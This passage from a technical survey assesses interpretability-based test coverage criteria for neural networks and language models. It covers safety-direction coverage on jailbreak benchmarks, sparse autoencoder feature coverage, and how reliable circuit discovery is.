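AdaRACC, a version of RACC that sets its thresholds from the calibration set, had the same problem. For safety feature coverage, it sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the absolute values of the calibration projections. On SorryBench, ordinary harmful prompts raised safety feature coverage by 29.24 percent, and jailbreaks raised it by 3.57 percent.

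Harmless prompts still added little at nearly all of these settings, so there is much stronger evidence that RACC is insensitive to harmless prompts than that it is sensitive to successful attacks.

Results for Vicuna 13B follow the same pattern. Adding harmless prompts to the SorryBench suite raised RACC by 0.14 percent and the neuron-level score by 29.35 percent. On OR-Bench, jailbreaks raised RACC by 5.14 percent and ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 5.04 percent. Wei and colleagues did not test any model with more than 13 billion parameters.

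### A wider range of harms

RACC is more convincing as a measure of variety. Wei and colleagues built suites of 100 OR-Bench prompts from two, five or all ten categories of harm. Moving from two categories to five raised the combined RACC score by 21 percent on average, and using all ten raised it by 52 percent. The neuron-level score fell by 4 percent with five categories and rose by 1 percent with ten. Because all the suites were the same size, the number of prompts cannot explain the increase in the RACC score.

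Coverage on the three criteria for combinations increased most, by an average of 72 percent when the number of categories rose from two to ten. RACC would be most useful for unlabelled prompts, or for finding gaps within a category.

### Choosing which prompts to run

Testers often have more candidate prompts than they can run and check. Wei and colleagues simulated this with pools in which half of the prompts were paraphrases or harmless instructions. They divided each pool into batches and ranked the batches by how much they raised coverage. In the half of the batches that ranked highest, the share of useful prompts was:

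| Benchmark | RACC | Neuron-level score |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| OR-Bench | 67.1% | 37.6% |

Random selection would give about 50 percent, so RACC improves on chance by 17 to 20 points. The neuron-level score does worse than chance because it ranks the harmless and repeated prompts higher. Wei and colleagues compared RACC only with neuron-level criteria, but a filter that removes near-duplicates and harmless text might work as well without access to the model's activations.

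In a second simulation, 70 percent of the prompts in the pool were failed attacks. After each method had selected half of the batches, the full RACC score's selection contained 110 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 for the neuron-level score. RACC's selection also covered more of SorryBench's 44 categories, 37 compared with 33. On Llama 2 the advantage was smaller, with 81 successful attacks compared with 72.

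This is the most direct evidence that RACC can help testers find failures. Together with the weak results for jailbreaks in the controlled suites, it suggests that RACC, like code coverage, is better for choosing tests than for grading finished suites.

### Do the directions represent safety concepts?

To interpret the directions, Wei and colleagues looked at the prompts with the highest projections on five of Vicuna's first ten directions. They labelled the five deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The prompts fit these labels reasonably well, but the researchers looked at only one end of each direction and did not examine the other 59 directions. PCA also forces the directions to be at right angles, which sparse autoencoders do not. The model may not represent related harms, such as fraud and hacking, at right angles to each other.

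Some of the prompts that scored highest on the individual criteria seem harmless. The best prompt for pairwise coverage asked how the model protects user data from hackers. It exceeded the threshold on 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs, or 14 percent of the total. OR-Bench labels it toxic, and RACC has no independent way to correct a doubtful label.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) gives evidence for using several directions. Pan, Liu and colleagues found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B that governs refusal, and smaller ones for features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. They derived these directions from the changes that safety training made to the model's activations, which ties them more closely to safety than directions derived from variation among harmful prompts.

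*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found no separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models. In one experiment, the main directions of variation for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics problems. This does not rule out RACC's approach, because harmful and harmless prompts could still lie at different positions along shared directions. But it suggests that many of RACC's 64 directions may also serve ordinary tasks.

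The directions may also track wording. *False Sense of Security*, which Wei co-led, trained classifiers to distinguish harmful prompts from Alpaca's instructions. It then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on one set of prompts fell from 99.5 to 20.6 percent because the classifier flagged most of the harmless versions as harmful. RACC does not use such a classifier, but its harmless prompts also come from Alpaca. A stricter test would use harmless prompts worded much like harmful ones.

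Calibration and test prompts also come from the same benchmark in each experiment. Wei and colleagues keep the two sets separate, but prompts from one source can be similar in style and reflect the same view of what counts as harm. Calibrating on SorryBench and testing on OR-Bench would show how much the shared source affects the results.

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues varied the harms in the calibration set. They calibrated RACC on two OR-Bench categories at a time, then scored test suites that also contained two categories. Compared with a suite from the same two categories, the combined score was 10 percent lower when one category differed and 25 percent lower when both did. They take this as confirmation that RACC measures the concepts in its calibration set. However, a suite with two different categories still scored three quarters as high, so much of what the directions measure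 is not specific to those concepts.

The same result shows that RACC has no target for a kind of harm missing from the calibration set, so a suite that tests that harm thoroughly may score lower than one that repeats harms the set already covers. A tester who notices the omission can add examples and run PCA again, but this changes the directions, so scores from before and after are not directly comparable.

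## Sparse autoencoder features as coverage targets

RACC takes its targets from 100 prompts, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns thousands or even millions of features from a large, varied body of text. Researchers label these features afterwards. Each feature could be a test target, and the coverage score would be the share of features that a test suite activates. No published work appears to use these features as a formal test adequacy criterion. The closest attempts use them to choose training data or to find gaps in benchmarks. Several studies also question whether the features are reliable enough for testing.

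### Three features in two neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, explains that each feature gets its own direction in the activation space, but the directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

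Suppose that two neurons carry three features. Recipes activate neuron 1, tax questions activate neuron 2, and threats activate both. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such features from the activations x. Its encoder computes a list of feature activations f, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the original activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec·f + b_dec

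Training adjusts the weights W and constants b until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Unlike RACC's concept directions, they can outnumber the neurons. In the example, this encoder works:

recipes = ReLU(x1 − x2), tax = ReLU(x2 − x1), threats = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The decoder rebuilds x1 as recipes + threats, and x2 as tax + threats.

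| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recipes | Tax | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A tax question | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A threat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The recipe and the tax question together give 100 percent neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, but they cover only two of the three features. Adding a threat covers the third feature and leaves neuron coverage unchanged.

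Interference can also produce false coverage. A question about the tax on restaurant meals might activate both the recipe and tax directions, giving the activations (1, 1). The encoder's threat feature would then activate, and the tester would mark it as covered even though no test had involved a threat.

Accurate rebuilding is not enough to determine the features, because recipes and tax together explain (1, 1) as well as threats alone. Training therefore favours explanations that use few features. The older method minimises

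(squared rebuilding error) + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Threats alone add λ to the total, while recipes and tax together add 2λ. But the penalty also pushes correct activations towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with a rule that keeps only the k largest feature activations. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations and found that their measures of quality generally improved with dictionary size.

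To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The resulting label can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Feature Activation Coverage

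Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, introduced Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) to choose training data for language models. (They are not the Li and colleagues who criticised structural criteria in 2019.) They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, allowing 20 active features per token. A feature's activation on a text is its highest activation at any token. The method has four steps:

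1. **Choose relevant features.** GPT-4o mini reads the ten passages that activate a feature most, summarises them, and rates the feature's relevance to the task as "yes", "probably", "maybe" or "no". Features rated "no" drop out.
2. **List the targets.** These are the relevant features that at least one text in a large reference collection, the anchor set, activates.
3. **Find the missing features.** These are the targets that no text in the starting dataset activates.
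4. **Write text to activate them.** A language model writes candidates from the feature's description. The researchers show it one candidate that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, then ask for more. They keep only texts that activate the feature above a threshold.

The score is

FAC = (relevant features that the dataset activates) / (relevant features that the anchor set activates)

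If the anchor set activates features 1 to 4 and the dataset activates 1 and 2, FAC is 50 percent. However, the formula is flawed because it also counts relevant features that the anchor set doesn't activate. If the dataset also activates one such feature, feature 5, the score rises to 75 percent even though features 3 and 4 are still missing. A tester should count only features that the anchor set activates.

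The published scores seem to use a different denominator. For toxicity detection, in which a model learns to flag harmful requests, Li and colleagues found 214 missing features and report a FAC of 81.78 percent. That matches 175 out of 214, so the figure appears to be the share of missing features that were then covered, not the share of all relevant features covered. The score also depends heavily on the activation threshold, falling from 81.8 to 45.8 percent when the threshold rises from 0 to 1.

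### Results for training data

Li and colleagues compared FAC with seven other ways of generating training data, using the same number of examples for each. The table shows three of their tasks. Reward modelling means predicting which of two replies people prefer, and the win rate is the share of answers that a judge model rated above GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Task | Baseline | Best other method | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
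| Toxicity detection (precision-recall score) | 38.97 | 58.83 | 62.60 |
| Reward modelling (accuracy) | 62.90 | 72.75 | 76.22 |
| Instruction following (win rate) | 1.80 | 11.06 | 21.26 |

The toxicity test used 2,853 real user queries, 7.33 percent of them toxic, so random flagging would score about 7. FAC scored 62.60 with only 200 generated texts. But its gain over the baseline is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report the same baseline score for a version in which they trained only the final classifier, and there FAC scored 49.12. FAC's lead over the best other method is 3.8 points, about the size of the two scores' standard deviations (4.4 and 3.8). The lead is much clearer for instruction following.

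Across the generated datasets for toxicity detection, FAC had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained model's score. The datasets were the same size, so size does not explain the correlation. Li and colleagues also generated texts for randomly chosen features, and the model trained on those texts scored 50.61. Many of those features were presumably unrelated to toxicity, so this comparison tests relevance as much as coverage.

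A more direct experiment varied the share of missing features that the new texts targeted. With only the final classifier trained, targeting 30, 60 and 100 percent of them gave scores of 45.60, 46.62 and 49.12. The score also rose with coverage when the number of texts was fixed at 200. This is good evidence that broader feature coverage makes better training data, though the effect is modest.

### What a test criterion would need

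Li and colleagues judge data by what a model learns from it. Their experiments do not measure whether the data reveals what a finished model gets wrong, as a test suite should. Researchers would have to add a check on the model's answers before using FAC as a test criterion, because a question about burglary covers the burglary feature whether the model refuses or gives detailed advice.

The anchor set would also have to represent the conditions in which people will use the model, including rare and dangerous ones. For toxicity detection, Li and colleagues used 8,637 texts from an existing collection of chat data. A kind of harm missing from that collection would have no target, as with RACC's calibration set.

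Testers would need to settle the list of targets before scoring, and the list is sensitive to the relevance ratings. When Li and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the ratings at random, the new list of missing features had a Jaccard similarity of 67 percent to the original. The trained model's score fell by three points, but a tester would have had a substantially different list. Separately, two people confirmed 84 to 86 percent of the features that GPT-4o mini had selected, but they did not check the rejected features for relevant ones.

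Finally, researchers would have to show that suites with higher FAC expose more failures than other suites of the same size, as Inozemtseva and Holmes tried to do for code coverage.

Li and colleagues argue that FAC is "exact by construction", whereas coverage based on clusters of raw activations is only an approximation. In their proof, they define a feature as covered if a text activates it. Counting activated features then involves no error, while counting clusters can include features that the text did not activate. This is true but circular, because defining coverage by clusters would make counting clusters exact and counting features an approximation.

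FAC therefore measures coverage of the dictionary's features exactly, but not coverage of the model's behaviour. In the two-neuron example, the question about restaurant tax activates the threat feature, so FAC would correctly count that feature as activated even though the text contains no threat. The dictionary may also lack a feature for something the model does, and the model may fail on one text but not on another that activates the same features.

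### Finding gaps in benchmarks

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, come closest to using features to judge test suites. For each feature, which they call a concept, they calculate

coverage in a benchmark = (the concept's total activation) / (average total activation of all concepts)

One method for finding concepts that benchmarks miss averages each concept's activations over the tokens of each text, so that long texts do not dominate. It gives each concept a score for each benchmark, where 1 means that the benchmark activates the concept as much as the average concept. The method then averages these scores over several benchmarks and counts a concept as missing if the result is close to zero.

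In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, ten benchmarks on facts, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias together missed 314 concepts, about 1 percent of the dictionary, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". A simple coverage score for the ten benchmarks would be about 99 percent, leaving almost no room for improvement, even though most concepts had low coverage. A tester would learn more from the ranking of concepts than from the total.

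Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30 percent of all concepts. Such gaps may be acceptable, since a mathematics benchmark need not mention football. A language model rated between 4.9 and 34.5 percent of Llama's concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. Restricting the targets to relevant concepts would make the score more meaningful, but the score would again depend on another model's judgement.

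Some of the gaps are easy to confirm. The method identified compilers and computer security as under-represented in SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, and none of the benchmark's twelve source projects is a compiler or security tool. A tester could have learned this from the list of projects, but many benchmarks have no such list.

Bohacek and colleagues also score the model on each concept, giving more weight to questions that activate the concept strongly. Llama scored poorly on concepts such as politely rejecting requests, but the researchers warn that a low score may only mean that the concept occurs in difficult questions. They leave writing tests for the missing concepts to future work, so it is not yet known whether filling the gaps would expose new failures.

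### Comparing two models

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, use a sparse autoencoder to find kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. For each word, the autoencoder's input combines the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word with 768 numbers that represent the word in context. Those numbers come from a separate model, Longformer, so the autoencoder is not trained on the internals of either compared model. They scale the probabilities up to 70 percent of the input's total magnitude because the Longformer numbers would otherwise outweigh them.

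The autoencoder has 3,000 features, and an average of 50 are active for each word. For each feature, BehaviorBox collects the words that activate it most, up to 50. It keeps the feature if the median difference between the two models' probabilities for these words exceeds 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labels the group and checks the label, and the researchers correct or discard labels that do not fit.

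Tjuatja and Neubig applied this method to about 80 million words from websites, books, code and academic papers. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect, and models with chat training were better at predicting some features of dialogue. The method also found differences between models with nearly identical average performance.

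BehaviorBox could help testers decide which kinds of text to examine, and the only thing it needs from the models it compares is their probabilities. But it measures how well the models predict existing text, not whether their answers are correct or safe. Tjuatja and Neubig judge its findings mainly by qualitative inspection, and they do not calculate what share of the features a test suite covers.

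### Features that stay silent

If a feature fails to activate on text that matches its label, a tester will wrongly conclude that the tests don't cover that concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in Gemma 2 2B. They gave 15 passages that activated a feature to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new passages that activated it.

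Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Of 1,347 features in one large dictionary that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. When new passages failed to activate a feature, people judged 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. They judged 83 percent of actual examples the same way, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than to poorly written passages.

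These averages are a limited problem for coverage, because one test that activates a feature is enough to cover it. If failures are independent, two matching tests have a 2 percent chance of both missing a feature with a sensitivity of 0.86, and ten have an 11 percent chance of all missing one with a sensitivity of 0.2. However, Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rare or that did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79 percent of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, so the figures are weak evidence about rare features, which may matter most to a tester.

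Features can also fail systematically. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature for the phrase "living room" that detected it almost perfectly in English but did not activate on the French translation. One English test would cover the feature, and the coverage score would not show that the suite had no French tests.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

The list of targets also depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders don't produce a single correct list of features to count.

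A larger dictionary can split a broad feature into narrower ones. Tian and colleagues describe a related problem called absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to activate because a more specific one, such as "algebra", activates instead. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for mathematics, and a larger one has features for mathematics, algebra and geometry. Ten algebra questions would cover 100 percent of the small dictionary's features. The same questions on the same model might activate only the algebra feature in the larger dictionary, which would reduce coverage to 33 percent.

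Researchers disagree on which dictionary size is best. Larger dictionaries scored better on Gao and colleagues' measures. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that moderate sizes gave the most interpretable features in image models, judging by how well the features matched concepts that people had marked in the images.

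For some purposes, the size of the dictionary hardly matters. Li and colleagues' toxicity score was 59.74 with 16,384 features, 62.60 with 65,536 and 62.67 with 131,072. Bohacek and colleagues found similar broad themes when they analysed Llama's results with a smaller dictionary from Gemma, though the individual concepts did not correspond one to one. This is reassuring for someone looking for neglected subjects, but calculating a coverage percentage requires a fixed list of features.

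### "Reasoning" features and a few words

A feature can also activate on text that does not match its label. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most strongly activating words into the ordinary text.

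This was enough to raise the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations that Ma and colleagues report in most detail, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect. Many of the features that did not respond to single words responded to set phrases such as "Let's break down", so a test containing that phrase could cover a "reasoning" target without requiring any reasoning.

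Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds to write non-reasoning text that activated the feature and to paraphrase reasoning text so that it no longer activated the feature. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Such a persistent search might also defeat useful detectors, so it would help to know how features for simpler concepts fare in the same test. Ma and colleagues do not rule out that a model represents reasoning through many features together.

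### Comparison with simple probes

If features correspond to the concepts that a model uses, they should help detect those concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's raw activations and compared them with probes trained on sparse autoencoder features. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set, first from five methods that used raw activations and then from those five plus the feature-based probes.

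With plenty of balanced data, the feature-based probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the final test. They also did not consistently improve performance when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues say they do not mean this as a wholesale critique of sparse autoencoders. They cite a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which feature-based probes did better on safety-related data, but note that its baseline probes read only a single token. Features are attractive for testing mainly because they might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. The results suggest that testers who already know which concept they want to cover should try a simple probe first.

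### Features without a causal effect

Bal tested whether features that appear to match a concept have any effect on the network. He used a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, he looked for a feature in the autoencoder's dictionary whose direction closely matched it, then removed that dictionary feature and measured the change in the network's output.

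Two of the 22 matches had no effect in a well-trained autoencoder, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. They had no effect because the matching dictionary feature never activated when the real feature was present. This can happen when the network stores two features in opposite directions, such as +1 for A and −1 for B. A dictionary feature that computes ReLU(x) activates for A but never for B. The usual measure of similarity ignores the sign, so it counts the direction as a match for both. If a tester labelled this target B, tests containing B would never cover it.

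Bal also checked a published autoencoder for GPT-2 against 83 concepts. Only seven had a close match, and one of the seven had no effect. The sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is. Bal presents the toy network figures as results for an easy case.

### Replies to the causal evidence

*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chat model's personas, argues that removing a single feature to measure its importance gives an underestimate. Several features may share one concept, so the others can compensate when one is removed. The model may also recover the information from another token. The paper therefore argues for steering instead, which adds or subtracts a feature's direction and observes how the output changes. It acknowledges that steering pushes activations outside their normal range.

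Steering does not settle the matter either. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examined features that seemed relevant to answering multiple-choice questions. Stronger steering produced steadily larger effects in 51.8 percent of 8,256 feature-question pairs, compared with 46.6 percent for randomly chosen active features. Bal also found features that never activated for a concept but could still steer the network towards it. Such a feature might help a developer control a model but would be useless as a coverage target, because a test can exercise a feature only by activating it.

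If several features share a concept, a tester could treat the group as one target and count it as covered when any member activates. Tian and colleagues suggest studying whether groups represent concepts more reliably than single features do. Grouping would reduce false gaps but make the targets coarser. A mathematics group that includes the algebra feature would count as covered after a single algebra question, even if the suite contained no geometry.

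## How the cases choose which components matter

A criterion based on interpretability needs a rule for choosing which parts of the network to target. The table compares the five main attempts. IDC is the DeepImportance score, SNPC is the version of Neuron Path Coverage that compares paths, RACC uses safety-related directions, and FAC uses sparse autoencoder features.

| Criterion | Unit | Interpretability method | Data behind the targets | Settings chosen by hand | Check that the units matter | Number of targets |
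|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | combination of activation levels in one layer | layer-wise relevance propagation | training images | layer, number of neurons | comparison with random neurons when relevant pixels change | 64 to 486 with six neurons |
| SNPC | degree of similarity to a typical decision path | layer-wise relevance propagation | training images | α, β, clusters, buckets | masking, without an equal number of random active neurons | about 40,000 for the MNIST network |
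| Bayesian network criteria | interval of a hidden feature, or a dependency between features | principal or independent component analysis | training images | layers, features, intervals, ε | later tests on the Bayesian network, not the original | 625 table entries per feature (three features per layer, five intervals each) |
| RACC | direction, pair of directions or cluster | principal component analysis | 100 harmful prompts | layers, directions, thresholds | reading the top prompts for five directions | 32 to 2,016 per layer |
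| FAC | sparse autoencoder feature | sparse autoencoder, with labels from a language model | the autoencoder's training text and an anchor set | layer, dictionary size, activation threshold | people's review of selected features; comparison with random features | the relevant part of 65,536 features |

Only Xie and colleagues, who developed SNPC, switched off the selected units in the network itself to see whether its answers changed. They also used the results to choose their settings, including four clusters per class for three networks and seven for the other two. Seven clusters give 75 percent more targets than four.

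### Rarely used components

IDC favours neurons that contribute to many decisions, but those neurons may have little to do with failures. Suppose a vehicle classifier has 1,000 training images, ten of them taken in snow. If a "wheel" neuron adds 1 to the class score for every image, and a "snow" neuron adds 5 for each snowy image and nothing for the rest, IDC would rank the wheel neuron higher.

Now suppose the network misclassifies six of the ten snowy images and two of the other 990. An image that activates the snow neuron has a 60 percent chance of exposing a failure, compared with 0.8 percent for one that activates the wheel neuron. The wheel neuron is still worth testing because a fault there would affect many more images. But total relevance indicates how much damage a fault could do, and a tester also needs to know where faults are likely.

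The other methods can miss the snow neuron too. SNPC would leave it out of the abstract path unless most images in the cluster used it. A neuron that is 2 for half the images and 0 for the rest has a variance of 1, while the snow neuron has a variance of only 0.25, so principal component analysis would give more weight to the first. Wei and colleagues reduce this problem in RACC by drawing their calibration prompts evenly from the categories of harm.

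FAC handles rare features best, since one text in the anchor set is enough to put a relevant feature on the list. However, a language model judges relevance from a description of the feature, and that description doesn't show how well the tested model handles the feature.

Ranking neurons by their total relevance over misclassified images alone would have two drawbacks. The sample would be small, since Gerasimou and colleagues report 98.59 percent accuracy for LeNet-4, which leaves 141 errors among 10,000 test images. A ranking based on known failures would also direct testers towards more failures of the same kind.

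### What the training data left out

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, object to neuron coverage because a high score may only mean that the test images share the biases of the training images. If a driving network has seen only daytime roads, for example, its internals may contain nothing that represents oncoming headlights. A test set from the same collection could then cover every target without including a night scene.

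Collecting more images in the same way does not necessarily help. Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

squared error = c² × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × v

Here N is the number of possible images, n is the number tested, and v is the variance of the model's accuracy across images, at most 1/4. The correlation c measures whether images that the model gets right are more likely to enter the test set. If c is 0.1, v is 1/4, and the tester uses half of all possible images, the squared error is about 0.01 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0025, which is also the expected squared error from a random sample of 100 images.

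Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that testers would need half of all possible images to get within five percentage points of the true accuracy. This is an overstatement, because by their own limit c cannot be as high as 0.1 when the sample is smaller than about 1 percent of the population, and real datasets are far smaller than that. They are still right that a large sample can be badly biased, and they cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

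The criteria treat unfamiliar inputs differently. IDC assigns every input to the nearest existing combination. If a neuron's two clusters are centred on 0.1 and 3.1, a night scene that produces an activation of 40 counts as an ordinary high value and may add no coverage. SNPC would probably register the same scene as a poor match with the known paths.

The Bayesian network criteria can register such values if the tester includes the open-ended intervals. Berthier and colleagues also propose monitoring whether feature values in use drift from those in training. The tester can learn from such a warning that the list may be out of date, but not which behaviours to add.

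Code coverage similarly cannot reveal a function that the programmers forgot to write. Engineers find such omissions by checking the requirements. Testers of a neural network can likewise list the conditions it must handle, such as night, rain and snow, without looking inside it. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend assessing how a model makes decisions instead of relying on its test accuracy. Interpretability-based criteria are meant to do this, but they cannot replace that list of conditions.

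### Too few targets or too many

Coverage of coarse targets quickly stops rising as tests are added. Gerasimou and colleagues calculated top-k coverage for LeNet-1 on the original MNIST test set, then added noisy images or one of four kinds of adversarial example. Top-k coverage was 100 percent every time. Neuron coverage stayed at 23.8 percent, so coverage can stop rising far below 100 percent.

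Combinations of clusters across neurons give finer targets, but they soon outnumber the tests. A suite of 10,000 images could in principle cover every combination for at most 13 neurons with two clusters each, or eight neurons with three clusters each.

Some combinations may also be impossible. For example, ten neurons, each with a low and a high cluster, might form five pairs in which the two neurons can never both be high. Each pair then has three possible states instead of four, so only 3⁵ = 243 of the 1,024 combinations can occur. A suite that covers all 243 would score 24 percent, and the tester could not tell it from a poor suite.

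One solution is to count only combinations that appear in reference data, much as FAC counts only features that its anchor set activates. This removes many impossible targets, but it also removes any possible targets missing from the data, which may be the ones that most need testing.

### Evidence from circuits

The interpretation can also be wrong or change with the method, and research on circuits offers evidence of this. A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers believe carries out a particular task, such as addition. To find one, they commonly estimate how much each component affects the answer and keep those with the largest effects. A tester who chooses targets by importance selects components in much the same way.

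In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10 percent of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit was the set of components they kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this once for whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and once for individual neurons.

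They then measured consistency, the share of each prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed circuits and compared the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit with the average loss from removing another task's. These are the results for their main method, which estimates effects from gradients:

| Measure | Heads and layers | Individual neurons |
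|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity (extra accuracy lost) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

For most tasks, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same types, so the circuits do contain components that matter. But neither heads and layers nor neurons would make a good list of targets for separate abilities. Heads and layers are too general, so prompts about addition would cover many of the same targets as science questions. With neurons, about 96 percent of a typical prompt's circuit lies outside the task's circuit, so new prompts would probably keep raising coverage even if they all tested the same ability. In a smaller experiment on one model, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

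Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with a second method, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation as IDC and SNPC do. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23 for heads and layers, and 0.16 for neurons. Switching methods changed the list of heads and layers more than switching tasks did, since the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56.

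Small details of the procedure can matter as much as the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one trained with 75 percent of its weights kept at zero. The ten most connected attention heads in the two networks' circuits had a similarity of 0.67. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in the order listed. With random tie-breaking, the similarity fell to 0.03.

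Groups of connections in the two networks had a similarity of 0.163, compared with 0.155 by chance. This suggests that a tester can't reuse a list of targets after retraining a network, but it isn't evidence that the method failed, because the networks may work differently. Other results support the circuits themselves. When Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared only in the circuits for multi-step proofs, the sparse network's accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task. Its accuracy on the matching single-step proofs stayed above 99 percent.

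### Known mechanisms

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten small models whose builders had specified the correct circuit and four language-model tasks with published circuits. They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task. To judge a circuit, they replaced the signals outside it with activations from other prompts and checked how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts.

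For each of the ten small models, the best method reproduced at least 99.7 percent of the answers on average. An older method reproduced only 26 percent for one model and 59 percent for another. But even a perfect result doesn't prove that a method found the specified mechanism, because different circuits can produce the same answers. Published circuits are not always a reliable standard either. The one for completing Python documentation reproduced the language model's answers only 34 percent of the time.

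Geng and colleagues also examined the score that researchers commonly use to choose between circuits, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. On the language-model tasks, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same method. Most of these errors were small, and on average the circuit with the better score reproduced only one or two percentage points fewer answers.

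The errors were more common when Geng and colleagues replaced the outside signals with zeros. Across the four methods, the error rate on the language-model tasks rose from 18.0 to 41.2 percent. For one of the small models, altered circuits scored higher than the specified circuit in 71.7 percent of comparisons, although the share of answers they reproduced was 61 percentage points lower on average. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors, which is strong evidence that the replacements caused those errors.

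This weakens the masking evidence for SNPC, because Xie and colleagues also set everything outside a path to zero. They counted changed predictions instead of comparing probabilities, so the error rates do not carry over directly. Replacing the outputs outside the path with activations from other images would show whether their results depend on using zeros.

### One suite with two scores

Suppose one method selects neurons 1 to 8 and another, equally defensible, selects neurons 6 to 13. Together the lists contain 13 different neurons and share three of them, a similarity of 0.23. Li and Subramani found the same similarity for heads and layers.

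| Test suite | Score on the first list | Score on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises neurons 1 to 8 | 100% | 37.5% |
| Exercises neurons 6 to 13 | 37.5% | 100% |

One suite is adequate by the first list and poor by the second, and the other suite is the reverse. Two code coverage tools might differ slightly in how they count branches, but a programmer can settle the difference by reading the code. Nobody has a reference list for a neural network. Testers could combine the two lists or report both scores. Either would be more informative than a single percentage, though the methods that produced the lists may still miss the same component.

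### The case for a partial list

An incomplete list can still be useful for comparing test suites. Suppose a model has 1,000 distinct behaviours, and suite X covers 600 of them while suite Y covers 500, selected independently. If a tester checks a random 100 of the behaviours, X will score higher about 92 percent of the time.

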